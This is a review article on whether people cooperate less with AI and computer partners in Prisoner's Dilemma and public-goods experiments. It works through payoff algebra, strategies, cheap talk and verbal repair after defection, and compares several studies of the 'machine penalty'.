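# Human cooperation with AI partners in repeated games, and verbal repair after defection

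## What do these games measure, and what would count as repair?

AI agents from the firm Pactum now negotiate with human vendors on Walmart's behalf and close deals in days rather than the weeks or months they used to take, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a supplier deals with such an agent every quarter. Both sides do well if each is open about costs and delivery dates, but in any one quarter either side can do a little better by withholding its own information while the other shares. If the agent does this one quarter, the supplier may retaliate or carry on as before, and may not react as it would to a human buyer who had done the same. The agent may also apologise, since it can write fluent English.

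Game theorists call a situation like this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For decades researchers have paid people to play simple versions of these games with computers, robots and, lately, large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). The researchers want to know whether people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, and whether words can bring cooperation back after one player takes advantage of the other. Published answers differ, partly because the experiments compare different things and partly because "bringing cooperation back" has more than one meaning.

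### The game and its payoffs

The standard tool is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect. Defecting means taking the action that gains at the partner's expense. The table gives the points for each combination, with the row player's first. The points come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which people played this game with an AI chatbot. Every worked example below uses these points.

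| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| You defect | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 17 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, but if both players defect, each gets 17 instead of the 30 they would have earned by both cooperating. Researchers often add the condition that two rounds of mutual cooperation must earn a player more than one round of exploiting the partner plus one round of being exploited. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of the laboratory evidence, spells out this condition. Here, two rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 60, while taking turns exploiting each other earns 37, so the players cannot do better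 by taking turns.

In a one-shot game, which two partners play only once, a player who cares only about points should defect. A session with many rounds can still consist of one-shot games. Wang and colleagues had participants play ten rounds, but with a new partner each time, so nobody could reward or punish a partner for an earlier move.

In a repeated game, the same two players meet for several rounds, and each can react to what the other has done. If both know in advance how many rounds there will be, backward induction implies that they should defect in every round. They should defect in the last round because it is a one-shot game. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then change the last one, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Backward induction predicts real players' behavior poorly. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*,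 Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the game's parameters significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, when backward induction predicts no cooperation. Cooperation does tend to collapse near a known end, and Dal Bó and Fréchette treat that collapse as a hallmark of fixed-length games. A drop in cooperation in the final rounds of a fixed-length game with a robot is therefore weak evidence about how people treat robots.

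Experimenters can avoid a known final round by letting chance decide after each round whether another follows, with a fixed continuation probability. At 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, and because the probability is fixed, players can expect as many further rounds in round ten as in round one. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared such games with fixed-length controls and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that moving from one-shot games to a continuation probability of 0.75 raised cooperation fourfold in that experiment.

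People have to learn how much the chance of future rounds matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimated how first-round cooperation changes when the continuation probability rises from about 0.1 to about 0.9, for one fixed set of payoffs. Cooperation rises from 49 to 62 percent in a person's first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth. An experiment in which each person plays only one repeated game, however long, therefore mostly measures how people behave before they have learned this.

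### What the future is worth at 0.8

Take a partner who follows Grim Trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for good. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns 30 points a round for as long as the game lasts. With a continuation probability of 0.8 the expected total is

30 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.8² × 30 + … = 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150.

A player who defects in the first round earns 37 at once. From then on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and each further round brings 17. A stream of 17s is worth 17 / 0.2 = 85, and it begins only if the game goes on, so the total is

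37 + 0.8 × 85 = 105.

The extra 7 points today cost 52 points of expected future earnings, and the player ends 45 points worse off. With a lower continuation probability the future weighs less. Writing δ for that probability, cooperation is the better choice when

30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 37 + δ × 17 / (1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives δ ≥ (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35. The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from exploiting a cooperator and from mutual defection. Below 0.35, even the harshest possible punishment cannot make cooperation worthwhile. A δ of 0.8 is well above this threshold.

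In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that they faced a computer, that it would play Grim Trigger throughout each game, and what that meant. The same algebra with their payoffs gives a threshold of 0.5. Participants cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. Among students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7. But only 1 to 3 percent of people, depending on the sample, made the points-maximising choice in every round. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether people treat machines worse. These results do give reason to read the threshold as a guide to which games favour cooperation, but not as a forecast of what any one person will do.

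### Strategies, and why expectations decide

A strategy specifies a first move and a rule for every later situation. A few simple strategies recur in this literature.

| Strategy | First move | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate | Copy the partner's last move |
| Grim Trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for good |
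| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Cooperate | Cooperate if both players made the same move last round, otherwise defect |

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that Always Defect, Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat together accounted for most of the estimated play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions they reviewed. They also point out that such estimates are difficult because, as long as nobody defects, a player following Grim Trigger makes exactly the same moves as one following Tit-for-Tat or Always Cooperate. These strategies lead to different moves only after a defection, which is one reason the rounds just after a defection are so informative about a partnership. A very cooperative experiment may contain few such rounds.

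The plans also differ in whether a defector can make amends by deeds alone. Against Tit-for-Tat, a player can do so by defecting once and then cooperating through the partner's retaliation. That player earns 37, then 0, then 30 a round from the third round on, for an expected total of 37 + 0 + 0.64 × 150 = 133. This is less than the 150 from never defecting but more than the 105 from defecting for good, so returning to cooperation is worth one round of being exploited. Against Grim Trigger, no later move helps. If both players follow Tit-for-Tat, one stray defection can lead them to take turns retaliating for the rest of the game. A few words between the players might stop this, which the plans alone cannot do.

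None of this guarantees that cooperation starts. If the partner always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 17 and doesn't change what the partner does later, so the best reply is to defect from the start. Two players who always defect are therefore in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing plan alone. So are two players who both follow Grim Trigger when the continuation probability is 0.8. The payoff table doesn't determine which of these two equilibria a pair will reach. The row player's expected totals are as follows.

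| | Partner plays Grim Trigger | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| You play Grim Trigger | 150 | 68 |
| You play Always Defect | 105 | 85 |

Opening with cooperation gains 45 points if the partner plays Grim Trigger and loses 17 if not. It is the better choice when the player thinks the chance of a Grim Trigger partner is above 17 / (17 + 45), or about 27 percent. Dal Bó and Fréchette use this break-even probability to measure how fragile cooperation is, and find that cooperation becomes common only where that probability is low. In their pooled data, 14 percent of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game where lasting cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and only 49 percent did where it could.

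The break-even belief is sensitive to the continuation probability. With the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.5, lasting cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a player needs to be about 74 percent confident that the partner will reciprocate. Someone who gives a human stranger an 80 percent chance of reciprocating and a computer 60 percent should cooperate with both at 0.8, but only with the human at 0.5. The same beliefs would therefore produce a large gap between human and computer partners in a laboratory that used 0.5 and no gap in one that used 0.8.

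In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other to do next. The answers were generally accurate, and players differed widely in the strategies they thought they were facing. Players also carry expectations from one partner to the next. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, a person whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next game, even though the new partner was usually someone else.

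### The machine penalty and three comparisons

The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a machine than with a human in the same game. A similar effect appears outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at a junction to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver.

The definition is ambiguous because a machine partner usually differs from a human one both in what participants know about it and in how it plays. If cooperation drops, people may be reluctant to cooperate with machines simply because they are machines, or they may be responding sensibly to a partner that plays badly. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, use the term only for the reluctance, and warn that in repeated games odd behaviour by the machine can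 be enough to make cooperation break down.

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, has the design that separates the two most clearly. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a bot, a program that learned as it played. The researchers told each person, truthfully or falsely, that the partner was a human or a bot. The four groups had the following numbers of participants:

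| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 | 180 |
| Partner was a bot | 160 | 188 |

The two cells in a row differ only in the label. The partner is of the same kind in both, so any difference in cooperation must come from what people believe about it. The two cells in a column differ only in how the partner actually plays, since everyone has been told the same thing. The top left and bottom right cells differ in both. Experiments that tell everybody the truth and compare human partners with machines use this diagonal. They show how a disclosed machine does relative to the person it replaces, but they cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the play. If the machine plays unusually well, its play can hide a real reluctance to cooperate with it, and if it plays badly, a gap can appear without any such reluctance. Anwar and Georgalos's comparison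 of an AI with a human partner lies on the diagonal, as does Wang and colleagues' comparison of human partners with each of their AI agents.

Changing only the partner's label usually requires deceiving participants. Makovi and colleagues told some participants that their three partners were machines when every group consisted of people, and they defend the deception as the only way to keep the partners' behaviour from affecting the result. One-shot games without messages partly avoid this problem. The participant chooses before seeing anything the partner does, so even a truthful experiment compares the labels, along with whatever people expect machines to do.

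In a repeated game, the label soon affects how both partners play. A participant who trusts a bot less defects a little more, the partner reacts, and the participant then has a real reason to be wary. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues could observe this in their program, which keeps updating its target payoff and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that target falls. The target fell further when participants knew they were facing a bot. The whole gap is still due to the label, but by round 40 it no longer measures first impressions. The early rounds are a better measure of those, if the comparison is between participants whose partners have made the same moves so far.

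Labels can also differ in what they imply about money. If a human partner earns 0 points, a person loses out, but if a machine partner does, possibly nobody does. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found drastic differences in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what participants learned about it. In its online experiment with 1,198 people, participants showed machine partners more regard, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a human would receive the machine's payoff. Two experiments that use the same payoff table and call the partner a "computer" may therefore pose different moral questions.

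### Words after a defection

Economists call messages cheap talk when they bind nobody and sending them doesn't change the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests for whether a listener should believe a statement about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to do what they said. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true.

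In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. A speaker who is believed still earns more by defecting, and a speaker who plans to defect also wants to be believed, because the partner may then cooperate and raise the speaker's payoff from 17 points to 37. On the payoffs alone, talk should have no effect. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that real people often behave as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other does. For such people, the game is closer to a coordination problem, where talk is clearly useful.

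A proposal to cooperate can pass the first test when the game is repeated. With a continuation probability of 0.8, "Let us both cooperate until one of us defects" proposes an equilibrium, so a speaker who expects the partner to go along does best to go along as well. The proposal still fails the second test, because a speaker who plans to cheat also wants the partner to accept it. Farrell and Rabin discuss the same problem for two firms trying to collude on output. They argue that such talk may still help the firms reach the equilibrium that is better for both, so they do not conclude that it is harmless. They also note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experimental evidence generally supports this position.

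Verbal repair is cheap talk, spoken or written, that is meant to restore cooperation after a defection. Either side can attempt it. The defector may apologise or promise to do better, which works only if it changes what the injured partner expects. The injured partner may instead reproach the defector or propose a fresh start, which works only if it changes what the defector does next. Studies of apologies and studies of reproaches therefore test different things, even when both report the result as cooperation after a defection.

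Both players can gain from repair, because the rest of the game is worth 85 points to each if they stay locked in mutual defection and 150 if they start afresh. The injured player faces much the same decision as at the start of the game, with the same break-even belief of 27 percent that the other will cooperate, but now has a reason to think cooperation less likely. If an apology always worked at once, it would also remove the deterrent to defection. A player who defected, apologised and resumed cooperating would earn 37 + 0.8 × 150 = 157 points, more than the 150 from honest cooperation, so apologies that carry no penalty invite abuse.

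### Three meanings of "restores"

A study's conclusion that an apology or an appeal restores cooperation can mean any of three things, and each needs its own comparison group. As an invented example, suppose people cooperate with a disclosed bot in 70 percent of rounds until it defects. In the rounds that follow, they cooperate 30 percent of the time if the bot stays silent and 50 percent if it apologises. When a human partner defects and apologises in the same way, they cooperate 60 percent of the time.

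The apology did 20 points better than silence. Showing this requires a group in which the partner makes exactly the same moves but says nothing, because some cooperation returns without an apology. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, between 40 and 54 percent of participants, depending on the sample, cooperated at least once after their own defection had set off Grim Trigger, when cooperating could only lose them points. The computer had sent them no messages. A study without a silent group could easily credit such cooperation to an apology.

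The apology has not restored cooperation in the ordinary sense, because cooperation has not returned to the 70 percent the same people showed before the defection. In fixed-length games, though, cooperation falls towards the end even in pairs that had no such defection. A return to only 60 percent might be a full recovery if those pairs had also fallen to 60 percent by that round.

Nor has the apology lifted cooperation to the level people reach with a human partner, which is what it would take to remove the machine penalty after a defection. Closing that gap is a separate achievement from raising cooperation. Makovi and colleagues, who used a repeated game in which four people contribute to a common pool, let participants reward one another in some groups and punish one another in others. Each tool increased contributions among people who believed their partners were machines, and each left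 them contributing less than people who knew that their partners were human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues use "restore" in this sense although nobody need have defected: they hoped that advising people to treat the bot like a human might restore some of the cooperation that its label had cost. (The advice made essentially no difference.)

The human benchmark can also change during a game. In the same experiment, cooperation between people who knew their partners were human declined over the rounds until it roughly matched cooperation with the disclosed bot, which had started lower and held steady. A comparison of only the last rounds would have shown no machine penalty, even though people had not become more willing to cooperate with the bot.

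## Do people cooperate less when they know the partner is a machine?

Reviewers of this field usually conclude that people cooperate less when they know the partner is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats this machine penalty as a recurrent finding. The idea goes back at least to 1996, when Kiesler, Sproull and Waters published a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment on cooperation with people and human-like computers. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues summarize earlier evidence that people break promises to a computer more easily than promises to a human. But promises need conversation, which can change how people play with any partner. Games without conversation give a cleaner test because people know the partner only by its label and moves.

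In the two largest experiments with silent, repeated, two-player games, people cooperated less when they knew their partner was a machine, by between 10 and 23 percentage points. In smaller experiments, the drop ranged from zero to about 40 points. Researchers disagree about whether the drop occurs mainly in one-shot games or in repeated ones.

### What the label costs

Across both partner labels (human or bot) in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with a bot and 41 percent with a human. The difference arose mainly because the bot's learning algorithm, S++, avoided the decline in cooperation seen between humans.

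People who believed their partner was a bot cooperated less throughout the game, whether or not it was one. The researchers estimated the drop at about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage over a human partner. These participants probably earned less as a result, since people who cooperated more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.58 against bots and 0.52 against humans. Some of that correlation must come from the partner, however, because anyone paired with a cooperative partner will both cooperate more and earn more.

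In round 1, people cooperated slightly more with a partner labelled human, but the difference was not statistically significant. In rounds 2 and 3 it was significant, even after the researchers controlled for how often the partner had cooperated so far. In round 2, the label had about half as large an effect as the partner having cooperated in round 1.

The data don't clearly show that people cooperate as readily with a machine as with a person in the first round and hold back only later. If about half of participants were cooperating, the regression estimates imply a gap of roughly 12 percentage points in round 2 and roughly 3 points in round 1. But the 95 percent confidence interval for round 1 runs from about −4 to 11 points, so a 10-point penalty on the first move is also compatible with the data.

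The team told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and advised them to treat it like a human, but the advice did not work. It was a single sentence given before a long game, so we can't conclude much from its failure about what longer experience or better evidence might do.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had people play against GPT-4 Turbo but varied what they were told about their opponent. Each participant played 50 rounds against a supposed human, 50 against a supposed rule-based program and 50 against an opponent correctly identified as a language model. GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves in all three conditions, with instructions to maximise its own score. In the human condition, an experimenter in a second glass room posed as the opponent. People cooperated in 54 percent of rounds with the supposed human and in about 48 percent with either kind of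 machine.

Jiang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction as the larger experiment, but they had only 30 participants, all aged 18 to 29. The gap appeared among the 15 men, who cooperated 58 percent of the time with the "human" and 42 percent with the "rule-based" program. The overall averages imply that the 15 women cooperated about half the time with the "human" and slightly more often with the "rule-based" program. With groups this small, the difference between men and women could easily fail to replicate.

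Jiang and colleagues also measured how often the opponent made a cooperative move between a breakdown of cooperation and the next round in which both players cooperated. The figure was 44 percent for the supposed human and 36 percent for the disclosed language model. The researchers interpreted the higher figure as greater readiness to restore trust, but it could equally mean that the opponent had to make more conciliatory moves before the participant responded.

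### Machines that copy human play

Studies that truthfully tell people whether their partner is a machine usually compare a human with a machine that plays differently. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, avoided this by building an "imitator" from the recorded moves of 922 people who had played one another online. At the start of each game, the imitator picked one of those people at random. In every round, it drew its move from what that person had done after the same sequence of choices. If the person had never faced that sequence, the imitator used what they had done after a similar last round or, if there was no such round, what other people had done.

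Another 456 people played the imitator, knowing that it was an algorithm that mimicked human behaviour. Everyone played ten repeated games and changed partner after each one. In each round, two cooperators earned 90 points each and two defectors earned 40 each, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 120 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each group played at one of three continuation probabilities, which participants knew. The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round of a game, leaving out the first three games as practice. Its second column gives the break-even belief for these payoffs, which is how confident a player must be in the partner for opening with cooperation to be worthwhile.

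| Continuation probability | Break-even belief | With a human | With the imitator | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 41% | 26% | 15 |
| 0.55 | 56% | 53% | 30% | 23 |
| 0.85 | 14% | 77% | 65% | 11 |

All three gaps are statistically significant. Over all rounds, instead of only the first, the gaps are 13, 18 and 10 points. This is the strongest evidence for a machine penalty in repeated games, because the sample is large, nobody lied to the participants, and the machine played almost exactly as people do.

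The gap varies roughly as it would if people were less confident that a machine would reciprocate. It is widest at 0.55, where the break-even belief is near the middle and a modest loss of confidence matters most. But this pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers' tests can't confirm that the imitator gap differs between these conditions. Also, people who believed the description of the imitator had no reason to expect it to play differently.

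At the two lower continuation probabilities, participants who played the imitator earned slightly more per round, on average, than those who played humans (60 points against 57 at 0.4, and 65 against 61 at 0.55). The imitator earned 46 and 47 points, far less than a human in the same position. At 0.85, the same reluctance to cooperate with the imitator lowered earnings on both sides, with participants earning 66 points a round instead of 70 and the imitator earning 63.

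Across the three conditions, the estimated gap in first-round cooperation grew with practice, from about 12 percentage points in the first game to about 18 in the tenth, although the evidence for growth is borderline (p = 0.06). Blonski and colleagues also tested a program that had learned to maximise its own points. At 0.85 this program always opened with cooperation, yet only 57 percent of people who knew they were playing a machine did the same, compared with 77 percent when the partner was human.

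One weakness is that the machine's points went back into the research budget, and the instructions did not mention those points. Participants may have been less willing to give up points for a partner when no person would benefit, as the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues on machine payoffs suggests.

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had participants play Prisoner's Dilemmas in a laboratory, either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. Some games were one-shot, and others were repeated for a fixed number of rounds. Participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with people in the one-shot games, but less likely to do so in the repeated games.

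Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues distinguished two kinds of defection by considering each decision alongside what the participant expected the partner to do. Someone who defects when expecting the partner to defect is protecting themselves, while someone who defects when expecting cooperation is taking extra points at the partner's expense. The researchers call the second behaviour exploiting the partner, and they found that people were more likely to do it to the artificial agent than to a human.

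An earlier paper by the same team, *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2021), measured the gap using an AI trained on data from the all-human sessions to mimic human decisions. Over the rounds of the repeated games, cooperation ranged from 60 to 80 percent with humans and from 20 to 40 percent with the AI. The gap was present in every round, including the first, so the collapse in cooperation that usually comes near a known end can't explain it. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much cooperation they expected from their partner at the beginning of each task.

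This penalty is much larger than in the two big online experiments and calls for some caution. The 2021 and 2025 papers share a team and much of their design, so they should not count as independent confirmations of each other. Participants who expect the same opening move from a human and an AI may also expect different later moves. Someone who thinks only the human would retaliate has a selfish reason to defect only against the AI, even if both will probably cooperate at first. The researchers favour lack of empathy as the explanation, and they report that participants' decisions were less driven by emotion when the partner was an AI.

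### Experiments that find no gap

Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues (2023), in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, had 41 men play 30 rounds each against a supposed human, a computer and a roulette wheel. The same algorithm controlled all three opponents. Participants cooperated in about 12 of 30 rounds with the supposed human and 13 with the computer, but in only 9 with the roulette wheel. Given the standard error, it is unlikely that these men favoured the supposed human over the computer by more than about 5 percentage points.

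The rules of the game may explain this result. Participants always moved first, and the opponent saw their choice before responding. It answered defection with defection 90 percent of the time and cooperation with cooperation 67 percent of the time, so cooperating earned an average of €1.34 a round and defecting €1.20. A selfish player therefore had a slight reason to cooperate and very little chance to exploit anyone. If the machine penalty comes from a greater willingness to exploit machines, this game would mostly hide it. Participants also always played the human opponent first, so the effect of the label can't be separated from whatever the men learned in those 30 rounds.

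Cogoni and colleagues summarise earlier analyses of another group of men, which gave mixed results. One found that after a round of mutual cooperation, men were a little less likely to keep cooperating with a computer than with a human (80 against 89 percent). A second found no difference. A third found that after the participant had cooperated and the partner had defected, men were more likely to cooperate again if the partner was a computer. Cogoni and colleagues take this as a sign that people blame a computer less. If that held generally, cooperation might be easier to repair after a machine defects, at least in this respect. Their own experiment found no such difference, though many of the men never faced that situation with one or more of their opponents.

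The most careful null result comes from *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), which used a four-player game. Three people and one bot stayed in the same group for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every player, including the contributor. They told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI. Participants saw only the group's total contribution, not what each member gave.

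Contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels among the 236 people in the analysis. The difference was not significant, but that could reflect a small sample, so Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen size. This test, which they had not preregistered, ruled out differences above 5 tokens. Participants then played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with another member of their group, and their cooperation did not depend on whether the group had contained an AI. This game tested whether habits carried over from the group, so it provides little evidence about cooperation with a known machine.

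This experiment tested something different from the two-player experiments, because a participant who wanted to withhold tokens from the AI had to withhold them from two people as well. Participants also could not see what the fourth player did. Their contributions did not differ significantly between groups with a bot that gave everything and groups with a bot that gave nothing, which shows that the fourth player had little influence on their decisions. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge the difference from two-player experiments. They suggest that the human majority may have weakened the effect of the AI's presence, since Makovi and colleagues found that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

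Mutzner and colleagues also cite *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi and colleagues, 2025), in which 402 people played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given various genders. Overall, people's cooperation with partners labelled human and those labelled AI did not differ significantly.

A meta-analysis suggests that such results are not flukes. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which people interacted one-to-one with either a human or an artificial agent, and the two kinds of partner did the task equally well. Across 13 studies of strategic choices in economic games, the average difference was −0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.18 to 0.01). For a yes-or-no choice that people make about half the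 time, that is roughly 4 percentage points less cooperation with the agent, and at most about 9. The team's Bayesian analysis also favoured no difference, by about four to one.

The same meta-analysis found a far larger difference in prosocial behaviour (−0.65 standard deviations across nine studies), which includes sharing in dictator games, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. People seem quite ready to treat a machine as a competent opponent while giving it much less money.

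It is debatable how strongly the small average effect in strategic games counts against the machine penalty. The average pools several kinds of economic games, so it could hide a gap specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, so their analysis omits Blonski and colleagues' later experiment. Most of the studies they included, across all topics, involved a single encounter, and none used generative AI.

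### The gaps side by side

A positive number in the last column means participants cooperated more with the partner labelled human. In every repeated game, participants kept the same partner or group from round to round.

| Study | Game | Disclosure | Did the compared partners play alike? | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, at least 50 rounds | True label for about half, false for the rest | Yes at the start; the bot then adapted | About 10 points |
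| Blonski and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma with a chance ending; new partner for each of ten games | True | Almost; the imitator copied human moves | 11 to 23 points in first rounds |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, 2021 | Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length | Machine disclosed | Roughly; the AI learned from human play | About 40 points |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, 2025 | One-shot and fixed-length Prisoner's Dilemmas | Machine disclosed | Roughly; the agent acted as a human would | None in one-shot games, positive in repeated ones |
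| Jiang and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 rounds per label | Only the "language model" label was true | Yes at the start; the model then adapted | 6 points |
| Cogoni and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, 30 rounds per opponent, participant moves first | "Human" label false | Yes | About −1 point, not significant |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Four-player common pool, ten rounds | "Human" label false | Yes | 0.4 of 100 tokens, not significant |

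The gaps in cooperation are largest when two players choose simultaneously and each can exploit the other. They vanish when the participant has little to gain by defecting or can't tell what the machine did. Seven studies are too few to establish this pattern, especially since they also differ in payoffs, participants and type of machine.

### One-shot games or repeated ones?

Anwar and Georgalos consider the machine penalty clearest in one-shot games without communication, but Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty in repeated games and none in one-shot games.

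In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating resembles giving a gift, because it lowers the player's own points whatever the partner does. Zhou and colleagues found that people give machines much less than they give humans, so people should also cooperate less with machines in this game. When the game is repeated, someone who cares nothing about a machine's points may still cooperate out of self-interest, to keep the machine cooperating. By this reasoning, repetition should shrink the gap between how much people cooperate with humans and with machines.

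The opposite argument is that if people are more willing to exploit a machine than a human, cooperation with machines will be lower mainly in repeated games. Many people in a one-shot game defect because they expect their partner to defect, and they would do that with anyone. In a repeated game, they may have a partner who has just cooperated several times and will probably do so again, which makes exploitation possible.

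Blonski and colleagues' results make it doubtful that repetition explains the difference between the two cases. With a continuation probability of 0.4, six games in ten ended after a single round, and a player needed to be 92 percent confident that the partner would cooperate before cooperation was worth trying. Even in these nearly one-shot games, cooperation was 15 points lower with machines than with humans, and in the longest games it was 11 points lower.

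Differences in statistical precision may explain part of the conflict. A one-shot game yields only one yes-or-no decision per person, so if about half of people cooperate, an experimenter needs roughly 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap. In a repeated game, the experimenter can average many decisions by each person and detect a gap with fewer people. A laboratory could therefore find a drop in cooperation with machines in its repeated games and miss an equally large drop in its one-shot games. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had almost 700 participants and still could not exclude a 10-point gap on the first move.

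Practice might matter as well. In the first game of Blonski and colleagues' experiment, more than half of participants opened with cooperation against every type of opponent, and the differences in how they treated each type widened afterwards. People who make only one decision in an experiment cannot adjust in this way. This would make the machine penalty look smaller in one-shot studies even if experienced players treated machines equally badly in one-shot and repeated games.

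Neither precision nor practice can explain away the penalty in repeated games. It is less certain that the penalty is absent when two players meet only once. An experiment using Blonski and colleagues' imitator could settle that fairly cheaply, with the same payoffs, a continuation probability of zero and several hundred people in each group.

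## Why do people hold back from machine partners?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect. They might instead expect it to cooperate but feel little guilt about taking advantage of it. They might assume that nobody receives the machine's earnings, so nobody loses money when they defect. Or they might be following their community's norm for how to treat machines. More than one explanation can be true, and they overlap, since a person may feel no guilt because they think nobody loses money. But each one implies that different words would help after a defection.

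### Do people expect machines to defect?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game, once, and was told truthfully whether the partner was another participant or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same position had. In eight of the experiments, participants also predicted their partner's choice.

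The first four experiments used four games, with points worth two cents each. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 70 each, two defectors earn 30 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 100 while the cooperator earns nothing. Chicken has the same payoffs, except that two defectors earn nothing and a cooperator who meets a defector earns 20. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators earn 100 each, a defector earns 50 whatever the partner does, and a lone cooperator earns nothing.

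| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant, and the five rows average 68 percent for both kinds of partner. But people cooperated significantly less with the AI in three of the five roles.

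The clearest evidence against fear of defection as the explanation comes from second players in the Trust game. They knew that the first player had already cooperated, so they no longer risked defection, but cooperation with the AI was still 41 points lower.

Fear may have contributed a little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where slightly fewer people expected the AI to cooperate. But judging from the published counts, equal expectations would have closed only 3 or 4 points of the 13-point gap in cooperation. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 percent cooperated with a human and 54 percent with the AI. Among those who expected defection, the rates were 17 and 16 percent.

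Cooperation with the AI did not drop significantly when cooperating with a cooperative partner also earned the player the most points. This was true for the first player in the Trust game and for both players in the Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt results are also evidence against the idea that people mainly want to beat machines. Participants could finish ahead of a cooperating AI by defecting, though with 50 fewer points than if they had cooperated, and few defected.

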